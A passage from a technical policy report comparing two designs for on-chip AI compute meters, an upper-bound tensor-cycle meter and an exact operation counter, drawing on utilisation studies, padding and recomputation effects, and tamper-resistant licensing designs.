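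Some of AMD's instructions add two pairs of numbers in every thread, but the software counts only one pair, so it records 64 additions when 64 threads have executed 128. It also counts an integer multiply-and-add as one operation rather than two. These choices make little difference to a training total because nearly all the arithmetic is in matrix instructions, but a legal definition of an executed operation would have to specify how to count these cases.

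A counter of executed operations also counts multiplications by padded zeros. Suppose a program has only ten rows of data for a 16×8×16 instruction and fills the other six with zeros. The counter records 4,096 operations, of which 2,560 involve the data and 1,536 involve the padding. To leave out the padding, it would have to inspect the values, and it still could not tell a padded zero from a zero that belongs to the data. Its total would then depend on the contents of the matrices as well as on the instructions.

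A chip can also execute an instruction while some of its threads are switched off. This happens when a program treats some numbers differently from others, for example by applying a correction only to negative ones. All the threads in a group receive the same instruction, and a mask marks which of them should act on it. If 16 of 64 threads are on, a multiply-and-add yields the results of 32 operations. AMD's software records 128, as it would even if every thread were off. AMD also assumes that all threads are on when it defines its matrix count for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers. Counting every thread may overstate the arithmetic, but the counter does not have to read the mask, and a program cannot use a mask to hide work.

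With structured sparsity, the formula gives too high a number because it includes operations that the chip skips. For a sparse instruction with dimensions 16×8×32, it gives 8,192 operations, but a counter of executed operations should add only 4,096. Nvidia's separate counts for sparse and dense instructions would let a regulator include or exclude the skipped operations, if it knew whether the sparse count already included them.

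The right correction for sparsity also depends on the chip. Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* examines compiler code for AMD's GFX1250 design, where each sparse matrix instruction seems to do less work than a dense one. This was not the case on RDNA4, an AMD design for graphics cards. The two designs differ in whether a sparse instruction covers a longer row of numbers than its dense counterpart, so a lookup table that treated both designs alike would be wrong for one of them.

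The formula omits some of the arithmetic that low-precision formats involve. Four bits can encode only 16 values, so programs divide a table of FP4 numbers into small blocks and store a scaling factor for each block. An NVFP4 block holds 16 numbers, according to the documentation of Triton, a language for writing GPU programs. The chip has to multiply the numbers in each block by that block's scaling factor at some point, and Blackwell can do this within the matrix instruction.

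How much arithmetic this adds depends on when the chip applies the factors. Multiplying 16 pairs of numbers and adding up the products takes 32 operations. If the chip then multiplied the sum by the scaling factors of both blocks, it would execute two more operations, or about 6% more. It could instead scale every number before the matrix multiplication begins. For dimensions of 128×256×256, which Pedersen and colleagues describe as typical for a unit of NVFP4 work, that would add about 98,000 multiplications to 16.8 million operations, or about 0.6%.

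The formula gives the same reading in both cases because it leaves out the scaling. If a program instead scaled the numbers with separate instructions on the CUDA cores, a counter that covered those cores would also count the extra multiplications. Two chips could then produce different readings for the same mathematical task.

An operation counter can keep a separate total for each number format, which leaves open whether an operation in FP4 should count as much as one in BF16. Suppose a run executes 10^24 operations in BF16 and 3 × 10^24 in FP4. If all operations count equally, as they do under the European Commission's guidelines, the total is 4 × 10^24. If a rule instead weighted each operation by its number of bits relative to 16, the total would be 1.75 × 10^24. A regulator could calculate either figure from the same readings. With AMD's combined count for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, however,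 the regulator could not tell whether the 3 × 10^24 operations should add 0.75 × 10^24 to the weighted total, as 4-bit operations would, or 1.125 × 10^24, as 6-bit operations would.

These totals count operations in the format the hardware used, so when Nvidia's library sends TF32 work to the 16-bit circuits, the operations appear in the 16-bit total. If a program replaced each TF32 multiplication with three 16-bit ones to preserve accuracy, the count would roughly triple, even though the programmer asked for the same result.

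### Executed and required operations

Once these rules are fixed, a counter can give an exact total of executed operations. That total can still be higher than the number the model's mathematics requires, for example because of padding.

A program for multiplying large matrices divides the result into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads. It also works through the rows and columns it is multiplying in steps of a fixed length. If a dimension of the matrix isn't a multiple of the tile's length in that dimension, the program fills the last tile with zeros and computes it in full. Pedersen and colleagues express this by rounding each dimension up:

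padded length = ⌈length ÷ tile length⌉ × tile length

The brackets mean that any fraction rounds up to the next whole number. The number of executed operations is then:

executed operations = 2 × padded M × padded N × padded K

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices requires 2 × 1,000³ = 2 billion operations. If the program uses tiles of length 128 in every dimension, it needs eight tiles per dimension, because 1,000 / 128 is about 7.8. This pads each dimension to 8 × 128 = 1,024, so the chip executes 2 × 1,024³, or about 2.147 billion, operations, which is about 7% more than the multiplication requires.

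The same multiplication can produce a different count with different software. If the tiles measured 256 by 160 and the program worked in steps of 64, the padded dimensions would be 1,024, 1,120 and 1,024. The chip would execute 2.349 billion operations, 17% more than the mathematics requires. Developers usually let Nvidia's library choose the tile based on the matrix's shape, the number format and the chip. A software update could therefore change the reading without any change to the model.

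Some programs also group tiles into clusters and round the number of tiles up to fill the last cluster. A matrix with 1,152 rows fits exactly into nine tiles of 128 rows. If each cluster contains two tiles, the program needs ten tiles, which cover 1,280 rows, and it executes 11% more operations than required. For the large matrices in most training runs, padding usually adds only a few per cent, because the last tile is a small part of the matrix.

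The effect is far greater when a matrix has very few rows. Multiplying a single row of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096×4,096 table requires about 34 million operations. The 16×8×16 instruction has room for 16 rows, so the program fills the other 15 with zeros and the chip executes 537 million operations, 16 times the required number. With a tile of 64 rows, the factor would be 64. Matrices with so few rows can occur when a language model writes an answer for one user, one token at a time. Training processes many tokens together, so it can fill the rows with data.

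An upper-bound meter includes this padding too, so switching to an operation counter would not remove it from the reading.

Recomputation also raises the count. A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the chip works out how to correct the model. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so a program that has discarded them has to calculate them again. The recalculated activations are useful, but the count includes the arithmetic for them twice.

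Let F be the number of operations in a forward pass. The backward pass takes about 2F, so an ordinary training step takes about 3F. If the program recomputes all the activations, it repeats the forward pass and the step takes about 4F. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token then becomes eight. If the program recomputes activations for only half of the forward pass's arithmetic, the step takes about 3.5F.

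Pedersen and colleagues found this difference in a real training run of an 8-billion-parameter image and video generation model on 256 GB200s. The training software reported a utilisation of 26%, but their estimate from tensor activity and clock speed was 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and including it raised the software's figure to 33%. The original 26% described the arithmetic the model required, while the 34% was close to what the chips had executed, so neither was a mistake in measuring the hardware.

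The number of required operations can be wrong too, because someone has to derive it from the model's design. In another run that Pedersen and colleagues examined, the model compressed the data for each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to specialised parts of the network, called experts. The formula in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, calculated the operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, and so overstated them by a factor of about three. An operation counter would have avoided this error, since its count depends only on which instructions the chip executed.

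Because a counter works independently of the model's design, it also can't distinguish necessary from unnecessary arithmetic. Suppose two developers train the same model, which requires 8 × 10^24 operations. One has enough memory to keep all the activations and chooses tiles that fit the matrices exactly, so its chips execute 8 × 10^24 operations. The other recomputes all the activations and loses 7% to padding, so its chips execute about 1.14 × 10^25. An exact count puts only the second developer above the EU threshold, although the additional arithmetic does not make its model more capable.

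The European Commission lets providers leave out recomputed activations, so the developer with the higher reading could ask for a correction. The counter could not show how much was recomputed, because recomputing an activation uses the same instructions as computing it the first time. A regulator would need evidence from the training software. The correction could be large enough to make lying worthwhile, since a developer that recomputed nothing but claimed to have recomputed every activation could cut its reported total by a quarter.

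## How far apart the two readings are

In the small matrix example, the upper-bound meter read 1,000 operations when the chip had executed 600, because some circuits were idle. On real chips, a meter's total for ordinary matrix multiplication nearly matches the number of operations executed if the meter counts only cycles in which the tensor cores are active and uses the peak rate for the right number format. The gap can be much larger than in the example if the meter times activity beyond the tensor cores, assumes a faster number format than the program used, or converts seconds into cycles at the rated clock speed.

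Most of the evidence comes from Pedersen and colleagues, the Nvidia engineers, who wanted to find wasted computing time rather than enforce a threshold. MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks across a group of Nvidia's clusters, well below the 35% to 50% that the engineers consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU, so the engineers estimated utilisation from tensor activity and clock speed, which the chips already report. They tested the estimate on 3,500 controlled matrix multiplications, 608 training jobs and a long training run on 6,144 chips.

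### Controlled matrix multiplications

The engineers first measured how many operations padding adds. They multiplied square matrices with 128 to 16,384 rows, in steps of 128, and about 1,000 more of random size. They used Nsight Compute to count the executed operations. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows, padding added 2% to 3% on average when the size was a multiple of 128, and about 5% when it was random. The maximums were about 9% and 12%, respectively. Below 512 rows, padding could add more than 50%, but large models rarely use matrices that small in training.

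For the main test, they ran 500 multiplications with random dimensions for each of seven combinations of chip and format. Each multiplication repeated for five minutes while a profiling tool sampled tensor activity and clock speed 10,000 times a second. Because the engineers knew the dimensions and measured the speed, they could calculate the MFU exactly. They then ran each multiplication once under Nsight Compute to count the executed operations, and corrected the estimate for padding:

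corrected estimate = tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ rated clock speed) × (required operations ÷ executed operations)

Comparing this estimate with the MFU is equivalent to comparing the two meters. Let A be the total calculated from active tensor cycles, E the number of executed operations and R the number of required operations. The corrected total is A × R ÷ E, which equals R only if A equals E, meaning that active cycles multiplied by the peak rate per cycle give the same number as an operation counter.

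The table shows the average size of the error, in percentage points of utilisation, and the share of multiplications with an error of at most 2 points.

| Chip | Format | Average error before correction | Average error after correction | Within 2 points before | Within 2 points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100 | TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
| H100 | FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
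| GB200 | FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200 | TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
| GB200 | FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
| GB200 | NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

On the H100 in FP16, the average error after correction was 0.06 percentage points. For a multiplication running at 60% utilisation, that would be about 0.1% of the operations. The errors before correction are larger because they include padding, but an operation counter also counts padding, so padding does not make the two readings differ.

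Idle circuits probably make so little difference here because programs pad their data to fit the fixed dimensions of tensor-core instructions, so circuits that would otherwise sit idle execute operations on the padding.

The GB200 results are less reassuring for anyone who needs an upper bound, because the corrected estimates were still about 1 percentage point too low. In a separate GB200 test, utilisation was about 55%, and at that level 1 point is nearly 2% of the operations. In FP8, the correction slightly increased the average error, presumably because padding had been offsetting part of the shortfall. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that the shortfall comes from sampling the hardware counters. A meter that counted every active cycle would not need to sample, but they did not test one.

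Sampling the clock speed adds a smaller error. The engineers ran FP16 multiplications on a GB200 for 3,000 seconds and compared readings taken every second with less frequent ones. With a reading every 30 seconds, the estimate stayed within 0.22 points of the one-second figure 95% of the time, and with one every five seconds, it stayed within 0.07. These errors can go in either direction, so a regulator who wanted a guaranteed upper bound from sampled data would have to add a margin for them, and a larger one for the shortfall on the GB200.

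All the authors work for Nvidia, and both the activity readings and the operation counts came from Nvidia's tools. The known matrix dimensions provide some check on those tools, since a large error in either would have shown up in the comparison with the MFU. But the tests covered only dense multiplications, and nobody was trying to make the readings disagree.

### Training jobs

A training job mixes matrix multiplication with other work, and nobody knows its true number of operations in advance. So for the 608 jobs, Pedersen and colleagues could only compare their hardware estimate with the MFU that the training software reported. The jobs all ran on H100s between 27 August and 10 September 2025, used between 8 and 5,888 chips each, and came from 26 users in one research group.

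The hardware estimate averaged 25.0% and the software estimate 25.1%, but for individual jobs the two differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average reading. Their correlation was 0.53, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A regulator who looked only at the fleet's average would have missed most of this disagreement, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

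Some of the errors were in the software. One job on 288 chips had a reported MFU of 54.27%, which would have made it one of the most efficient in the fleet, but the hardware estimate was 25.58%. It ran the model whose experts worked on compressed data, and the software had overstated that model's operations about threefold. With the right formula, the job's MFU was 18.45%.

The hardware estimate for that job was still 39% higher than the corrected MFU. Padding alone would not usually add this much for large matrices. Recomputing all activations would make the program execute a third more operations than required, and another 4% for padding would bring the excess to 39%. Pedersen and colleagues do not say whether the program did this, so it is only one possible explanation.

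Another error affected models that combine several kinds of layers. The software counted every layer as a standard transformer layer and reported an MFU of 24.51%, while the hardware estimate was 15.56%. After the engineers corrected the formula, the software reported 17.8% to 18.0% for later runs of a similar model on 1,536 chips, compared with hardware estimates of 18.5% to 18.7%.

The two errors affected 82 jobs. Without those jobs, the correlation rises from 0.53 to 0.78, and the share of jobs with a gap of more than 10 points falls from 21.8% to 16.7%. (The study also says that 79.4% of all the jobs were within 10 points. Together with the 21.8%, that makes slightly more than 100%, so at least one of the figures must be a little off.)

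Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large gaps consistently came from mistakes in the software's formulas. That is true of the cases they describe, but the two known mistakes cannot explain the large gaps in about 88 of the remaining 526 jobs (16.7%), which make up two-thirds of all jobs with large gaps. The 48 jobs that ran on 16 chips had an average gap of 12.2 points and varied little, which suggests a common cause that the study does not identify.

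Agreement was better on large jobs, with an average gap below 5 percentage points in every size group of at least 768 chips. Gaps in percentage points can understate the disagreement, because the error in a compute total depends on the gap relative to MFU. The nine jobs on 5,888 chips had an average gap of 1.5 points, but their MFU was 13.6%, so the gap was about 11% of the reported operations. For the 49 jobs on 1,024 chips, a gap of 4.1 points on an MFU of 35.0% was about 12%. Padding and recomputation probably account for part of the gap, since the hardware estimate includes all executed operations and MFU counts only required ones.

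The 6,144-chip run used GB200s and mixed BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. Over 711 hours of training, the correlation between the two figures at individual moments was 0.718. It rose to 0.977 when the engineers averaged the figures over each of the run's 174 jobs, because averaging smoothed out brief changes in the workload and errors in the sampled clock speed. The same smoothing would help a compute meter, which has to measure a total over months rather than give a precise reading every minute.

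A high correlation does not rule out a constant error, however, because the correlation would have been just as high if the hardware estimate had been 10% too low in every job. The two figures also agreed to within 1 point on average, both when the run mixed formats and when it used only BF16, which is more useful for a meter. Pedersen and colleagues show this run's utilisation only relative to its average, so readers cannot tell what share of the operations 1 point represents. The comparison also took the share of operations in each format from the software.

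### Checks by other groups

An independent test on H100s supports the correction for clock speed. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) used a newer interface to the chips' counters at RWTH Aachen University. SM activity, the reading for the processor blocks, was sometimes higher than the reading for the whole chip, which would be impossible if both were shares of the same period. This happens because SM activity is a share of clock cycles, while the whole-chip reading is a share of time, and an idle chip lowers its clock.

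Suppose a chip works for 30 seconds at 1,800 MHz and then idles for 30 seconds at 345 MHz. It is busy half the time, but 84% of its cycles fall in the busy half. Multiplying that 84% by a full minute at 1,800 MHz would overstate the busy cycles by 68%. Using a single clock speed sampled in the idle half would make the result 68% too low. Using the average of many samples, about 1,070 MHz, would give the right answer. This may partly explain why Pedersen and colleagues found much better agreement over whole jobs than at single moments.

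The Aachen group compared two of the interface's readings with Nsight Compute on a chemistry program, a standard supercomputer benchmark and a suite of scientific test programs. SM activity was off by an average of 28.35 points and occupancy by 8.74. Occupancy measures how many warps are present out of the number a block can hold. Correcting for the clock speed reduced the errors to 2.31 and 0.95 points. The comparison did not include tensor activity, but the group saw that it too could exceed the whole-chip reading and concluded that it seems to depend on the clock. The result therefore supports the method of Pedersen and colleagues but does not confirm the 0.06-point error.

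According to Wassermann and colleagues, the interface calculates its readings from counters that run continuously, so it does not miss short bursts of work. It returns only the average between two samples, not the raw totals. An H100 may therefore already keep the running total of active tensor cycles that a cycle-based meter needs, even though users cannot retrieve it.

Cloud companies already use tensor activity as a rough bound on MFU. CoreWeave's *Measuring MFU and job performance* describes it to customers as an upper bound when a training job depends mainly on the tensor cores. The few published numbers from other users are consistent with this. Linux Kernel Journey's *Understanding GPU Monitoring* reports an MFU of about 45.5% and tensor activity of about 48% for a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 H100s, but gives few details of the set-up. If both figures are right, the clock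 must have averaged at least 1,735 MHz, because at a lower speed the tensor cores could not have executed that many operations in 48% of the cycles.

Correct readings can still produce a total that is too low if they are combined in the wrong formula. Panchal's *Beyond nvidia-smi*, a talk at the FOSDEM software conference, suggests estimating throughput as peak throughput × SM activity × tensor activity. Tensor activity is already an average over all the processor blocks, so multiplying it by SM activity discounts the idle blocks twice. In the job that Linux Kernel Journey describes, SM activity was about 80%, so this formula would give 38% of the peak, less than the 45.5% that the model required.

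### Broader meanings of "active"

The close agreement in the controlled tests disappears when a meter times the whole chip. Most engineers first see the "GPU utilisation" figure in nvidia-smi, Nvidia's basic monitoring tool. It is roughly the share of time the chip was running any program. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of monitoring data from a university-style shared cluster, points out that a job using one of an A100's 108 processor blocks (SMs) could still show as 100% utilised. An upper bound based on that figure would be 108 times as high as one based on SM activity for that job.

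Training jobs rarely leave that much of a chip unused, but the two readings can still differ greatly. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, ran almost 3,000 training tests on six types of GPU, one chip at a time. They varied the batch size, the number of text samples the program processes together. With one sample per batch, GPU utilisation on the Nvidia chips was 40% to 55%, but the MFU of an A100 was only 0.4%. With 128 samples, utilisation levelled off near 90%, and the A100's MFU reached 28.1%. A bound based on utilisation would therefore have been at least 100 times the required operations for the smallest batch and about three times for the largest.

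On AMD's MI210, utilisation stayed at 100% for every batch size because its counter records only whether the chip is active. MFU ranged from 1.2% to 44.3%, so the same kind of bound would have ranged from 83 times the required operations down to 2.3 times. These ratios also include padding and the effect of lower clock speeds. Enskat and Wiesner switched off some software that makes training more efficient, so the gap would probably be smaller for a well-tuned job.

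The gap also widens when chips spend time waiting. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model trained on 256 H100s whose developers had accidentally left a debugging setting on. The setting made the chips exchange extra checking messages through the servers' ordinary processors, which left the tensor cores idle for most of each training step. Turning it off raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5. For the same amount of training, a meter based on powered time would have read about 2.5 times as high with the setting on as with it off, while active tensor cycles would have stayed roughly the same.

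Timing only the tensor cores can miss all of a program's arithmetic. In Panchal's example, a program multiplies 32-bit numbers on the CUDA cores, and GPU utilisation is 100% while tensor activity is zero.

### Estimates from electric power

Energy is another possible measure of a chip's work, but by itself it does not closely track the number of operations, because a chip that spends most of its time moving data still draws a lot of power. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, raising the batch size from 1 to 128 samples increased MFU by a factor of 36 to 72, but power by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.

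A small experiment on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a GPU, tried to correct for this by subtracting the energy that did not go into arithmetic:

estimated operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher ran 21 small training workloads with known operation counts, fitted the formula's constants on 14 of them, and tested it on the other seven. Over 200 random splits, the average error was 4.5%, and the estimates were only 0.4% too low on average. But in 59% of the splits, the estimate for at least one of the seven test workloads was off by more than 10%.

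The experiment tested neither meter, because it didn't use tensor activity or a hardware count of operations. Its reference figures came from the dimensions of the matrices, so they were closer to required operations than to executed ones. It also covered only 32-bit numbers and workloads that kept the GPU busy at least 80% of the time, and nobody tried to disguise a workload. The estimate was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so it would need a margin to serve as an upper bound.

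The two meters are also hard to compare directly on small boards. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on Jetson boards, could not collect all the counts it needed from them and used an RTX 3090 graphics card instead. It assumed that the number of operations does not depend on the hardware. This is true of required operations but not always of executed ones, because tile sizes can differ between chips.

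### One job under every reading

An invented job shows how the sources of the gap combine. Suppose a developer trains a model in BF16 on 1,024 H100s for 90 days, and the chips execute 20% of the operations that they could at their rated BF16 peak. Together they run for:

1,024 × 90 × 86,400 = 7.96 × 10^9 chip-seconds

Suppose also that the clock runs at a steady 1,352 MHz, the average Pedersen and colleagues measured under heavy load. The tensor cores must then be active in 27% of cycles, because each second contains fewer cycles than the rated peak assumes. The last two rows assume that padding adds 3%. Every figure in the table is calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

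| Quantity | Total (FLOP) | Total ÷ executed operations |
|---|---|---|
| Powered time × FP8 peak | 1.6 × 10^25 | 10 |
| Powered time × BF16 peak | 7.9 × 10^24 | 5 |
| Tensor-active seconds × FP8 peak | 4.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 |
| Active tensor cycles × FP8 rate per cycle | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2 |
| Tensor-active seconds × BF16 peak | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.35 |
| Active tensor cycles × BF16 rate per cycle | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1 |
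| Executed operations | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Required operations, without recomputation | 1.5 × 10^24 | 0.97 |
| Required operations, with full recomputation | 1.1 × 10^24 | 0.73 |

The highest reading is ten times the number of executed operations, and it is the only one above the EU threshold. Three factors multiply to produce the gap:

2 (format) × 1.35 (clock speed) × 3.7 (idle tensor cores) = 10

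The largest factor depends on how well the developer uses the chips. At 40% utilisation, the chips would execute twice as many operations in the same 90 days, but the reading of a meter based on powered time would not change, so the gap would shrink from tenfold to fivefold. The format factor would stay at two however efficient the program was.

The row for active tensor cycles at the BF16 rate matches the executed operations because the example assumes the close agreement that Pedersen and colleagues found on the H100. If a sampled reading fell 2% short, as it might on a GB200, it would miss about 3 × 10^22 operations in a job of this size. That is far less than the difference between any two of the looser readings, but it is an undercount, which an upper-bound meter has to avoid.

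A meter can use the BF16 rate only if it has data showing that the program used BF16. Nvidia's monitoring software already provides some of this data. Panchal lists an overall tensor-activity reading and separate readings for 8-bit integers, 16-bit numbers and 64-bit numbers, but none for FP8 or FP4, the formats that make the largest difference to the peak rate.

Interpreting the 20% in the example also requires knowing which peak it refers to. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports the MFU of its 8-bit training runs relative to the chip's BF16 peak, so that readers can compare them with its 16-bit runs. It also leaves recomputation out of its operation count. Both choices are reasonable for comparing training software. But if a regulator mistook such a figure for a share of the 8-bit peak and multiplied it by that peak, the total would be twice the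 number of operations the model required.

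## The circuitry and auditing each meter needs

On the H100, multiplying active tensor cycles by the right peak rate gave almost the same total as counting operations. The case for the upper-bound meter therefore depends largely on whether it is easier to build and check. Its counting circuit is simpler, but both circuits would be tiny. Most of the work is protecting the total from the chip's operator, which is the same for both meters.

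### The counting circuits

An upper-bound meter needs a signal that is on while a tensor core is working, a register that counts the cycles when the signal is on, and a peak rate. The chip doesn't have to store the rate, because a regulator can multiply the reported cycles by the rate afterwards.

An H100 has 528 tensor cores, so a central counter would have to add up as many as 528 signals every cycle. It would probably be easier to give each of the 132 processor blocks its own registers and add up the totals when someone reads the meter. A designer could save more circuitry by treating a block as fully active whenever any of its four tensor cores is working, but this would raise the reading when only some of the four are working.

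An operation counter needs the type, dimensions and number format of each instruction, a table of weights, and a circuit that can add a different number each time. The chip already decodes every instruction to execute it, so the counter could probably use the decoder's output. The counter also needs wider registers than a meter that counts full-block cycles. An H100 block can execute 8,192 (2^13) FP8 operations per cycle, so a register that counts single operations needs 13 more bits to run as long before overflowing. Counting in units of 512 operations, as AMD does, reduces the difference to four bits.

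A rough calculation shows the scale, although its inputs are assumptions and not figures from a published design. Suppose that a register needs 50 transistors per bit, and that the operation counter's table and wiring need another 10,000 in each block. With one register per block, the two circuits would compare as follows:

| | Upper-bound meter | Operation counter |
|---|---|---|
| Register width | 64 bits | 77 bits |
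| Transistors per block | 3,200 | 13,850 |
| Transistors in 132 blocks | 0.4 million | 1.8 million |
| Share of an H100's 80 billion | 0.0005% | 0.002% |

The operation counter would be more than four times as large and still take up almost none of the chip.

The upper-bound meter is also less simple if it has to be accurate. It has to get each instruction's format from the decoder to avoid counting BF16 work double on an H100. The operation counter needs only the dimensions in addition to that.

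An operation counter can also be simplified by leaving the weights off the chip. It would count how often each type of instruction ran, and the regulator would multiply those counts by the weights later. With ten sets of dimensions and four formats, each block would need 40 registers. However, a regulator who found a wrong weight could correct old readings without changing the chip.

### What chips already contain

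Both meters could build on performance counters already in Nvidia's chips, which let engineers read tensor activity and executed operations. Ansari cites an analysis by the research institute RAND that suggests adding logic to these counters to set a maximum value from a licence.

The Wave system uses detailed counters to check claims about the size of the model a GPU is running. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that Wave makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long to run (an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%). This reported slowdown makes continuous counting look impractical. The code in sept-usc's *Wave* measures the overhead by timing models with and without Nvidia's Nsight Compute profiler.

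Rahman and Tajdari attribute the slowdown to the profiler, which is very inefficient to run continuously. They read nine other quantities once a second, including power, temperature and clock speed, without measurably slowing the chip. But none of the nine is a count of operations or of active tensor cycles, so their result does not show that either meter would run without slowing the chip.

*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from a system for collecting performance counters from GPUs in everyday use. The paper puts the slowdown from comprehensive profiling at 2 to 10 times, partly because a profiler may run the same GPU program repeatedly to collect counters that it can't read together. Penrose uses only counters that don't require repeated runs, and reads them for a small sample of the programs that run. Its average slowdown was 0.045%, in an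 evaluation that combined measurements on real GPUs with a simulation of 100,000 GPUs.

Sampling on this scale leaves most of the work uncounted, so Penrose could not serve as a meter. But the difference in overhead suggests that the time goes into repeating programs and collecting results rather than counting. A dedicated register could add to its total while the tensor cores run, and software would need to read it only occasionally. None of these studies measured the overhead of running an operation counter throughout a training run.

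### Totals that users cannot erase

Users can reset a performance counter, but O'Gara and colleagues want a governance meter that can be reset only in agreed circumstances, such as when the chip receives a new licence. The meter also has to keep its total when the chip loses power, or an operator could erase the total by switching the chip off.

Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying the total to flash at regular intervals, perhaps once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. Five years of continuous use would require 43,800 writes at one copy per hour, or 2.6 million at one per minute. The design must also withstand an operator who deliberately cuts the power during a write.

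Another of their suggestions is to round the total up whenever the chip restarts. After a power cut, an H100 with hourly copies could add the most it could have executed in an hour:

3,600 seconds × 1,979 TFLOP/s = 7.1 × 10^18 FLOP

If the chip normally works at 20% of its BF16 peak and loses power once a week, the rounding would overstate the week's work by 5% to 6%, assuming the clock never exceeds its rated speed for tensor-core work. The correction is an upper-bound reading, so an operation counter that relied on it would no longer be exact.

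The chip then has to sign the total with its private key. O'Gara and colleagues prefer to generate the key on the chip, so that no copy exists elsewhere, and to list the matching public key in a registry. A verifier would also need to send a new random number with each request, and the chip would need to include it in the signed reply. Otherwise an operator could submit an old reading with a lower total.

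If someone alters the total before it reaches the signing circuit, the chip will produce a valid signature for the false number. The memory that holds the total and the connections between the processor blocks and the signing circuit therefore need protection too. These requirements are the same whether the registers count cycles or operations.

### Petrie's two designs

A chip can avoid some of these requirements by enforcing a limit instead of reporting a total. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to do this with an update to firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. A regulator signs a licence that allows one particular chip to run for a certain number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, records the licence's number so that the licence can't be reused, and counts down the cycles. At zero, the chip stops until it receives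 another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 running at 1,830 MHz would use them up in about six days. In that time, its tensor cores could execute at most 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, running entirely in FP8. An operator who switches the chip off loses the rest of the licence, so the design needs no permanent record of cycles and the operator gains nothing by cutting the power. A regulator could also add up the licences issued to a chip to get an upper bound on its cycles without reading a meter.

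The chip still needs protected memory for the numbers of used licences. Petrie suggests eFuses, which a chip can blow only once, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Alternatively, the chip could request new authorisation each time it starts.

Petrie's own four reasons for metering clock cycles do not include how well they track the operations used in training:

- Cycles are the closest proxy for the time a chip is in use, which is a simple basis for regulation.
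- The aim is to switch chips on or off, not to control their use in detail.
- All AI chips can keep track of clock cycles.
- A chip probably has several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering.

The first two reasons are about licensing and matter little for a compute threshold. Comparing clocks would help a meter that counts every cycle, but it would help less with one that counts only active tensor cycles, because an attacker could suppress the activity signal and leave all the clocks running normally. The tensor-cycle meter would need a different cross-check, such as power use, which is only loosely related to the amount of arithmetic.

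Petrie roughly estimates, without access to the details of the chips, that a firmware-only proof of concept could take three months and a more robust version six. The design depends on the chip's existing security features and would remain vulnerable to physical attack.

Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), addresses that weakness by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each controls a simple but essential task, such as routing data, and keeps its own allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one each time the block performs its task. These allowances would therefore count FLOP only if the task were arithmetic.

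Each security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Most of these are in the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The core of the random number generator needs about 70 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100.

Security could easily require more transistors than the difference between the two meters. In the rough calculation above, the operation counter needed 1.4 million more transistors than the upper-bound meter. Putting one security block in each of the H100's 132 processor blocks would take up to 5.3 million. A single signing circuit for the whole chip would take far fewer transistors than either, but an attacker would then need to defeat only one circuit.

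Petrie's main design also stores only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract. But a meter that signs its own readings has to keep a private key secret throughout the chip's life.

### How ready the parts are

Ansari grades on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four grades, between near-term and speculative. Using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, to prove what a program did gets the same grade. Proving a chip's identity and state to a remote party is near-term if it builds on existing commercial security features, but requires R&D if it must withstand a determined adversary. Since chips already count both cycles and operations, the low grade for metering probably reflects the lack of security more than the difficulty of counting. The grade does not distinguish between the two meters.

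Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. Reusing performance counters would be cheapest but weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access them. Petrie's security blocks offer redundancy, but they are physically exposed across the chip. A separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure and might slow the data going in and out of the chip. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and sufficiently wide deployment another four years.

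### What an auditor has to check

An enclosed processor would also make auditing easier. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that the processor can be smaller and simpler than an AI chip, and that its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the chip maker's trade secrets. Auditors could compare that design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Another option is to run the same checks on processors from several manufacturers and compare the results.

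However, the signals that feed either meter would still come from inside the AI chip, whose design is usually secret. An auditor would have to check the following:

| Item | Upper-bound meter | Operation counter |
|---|---|---|
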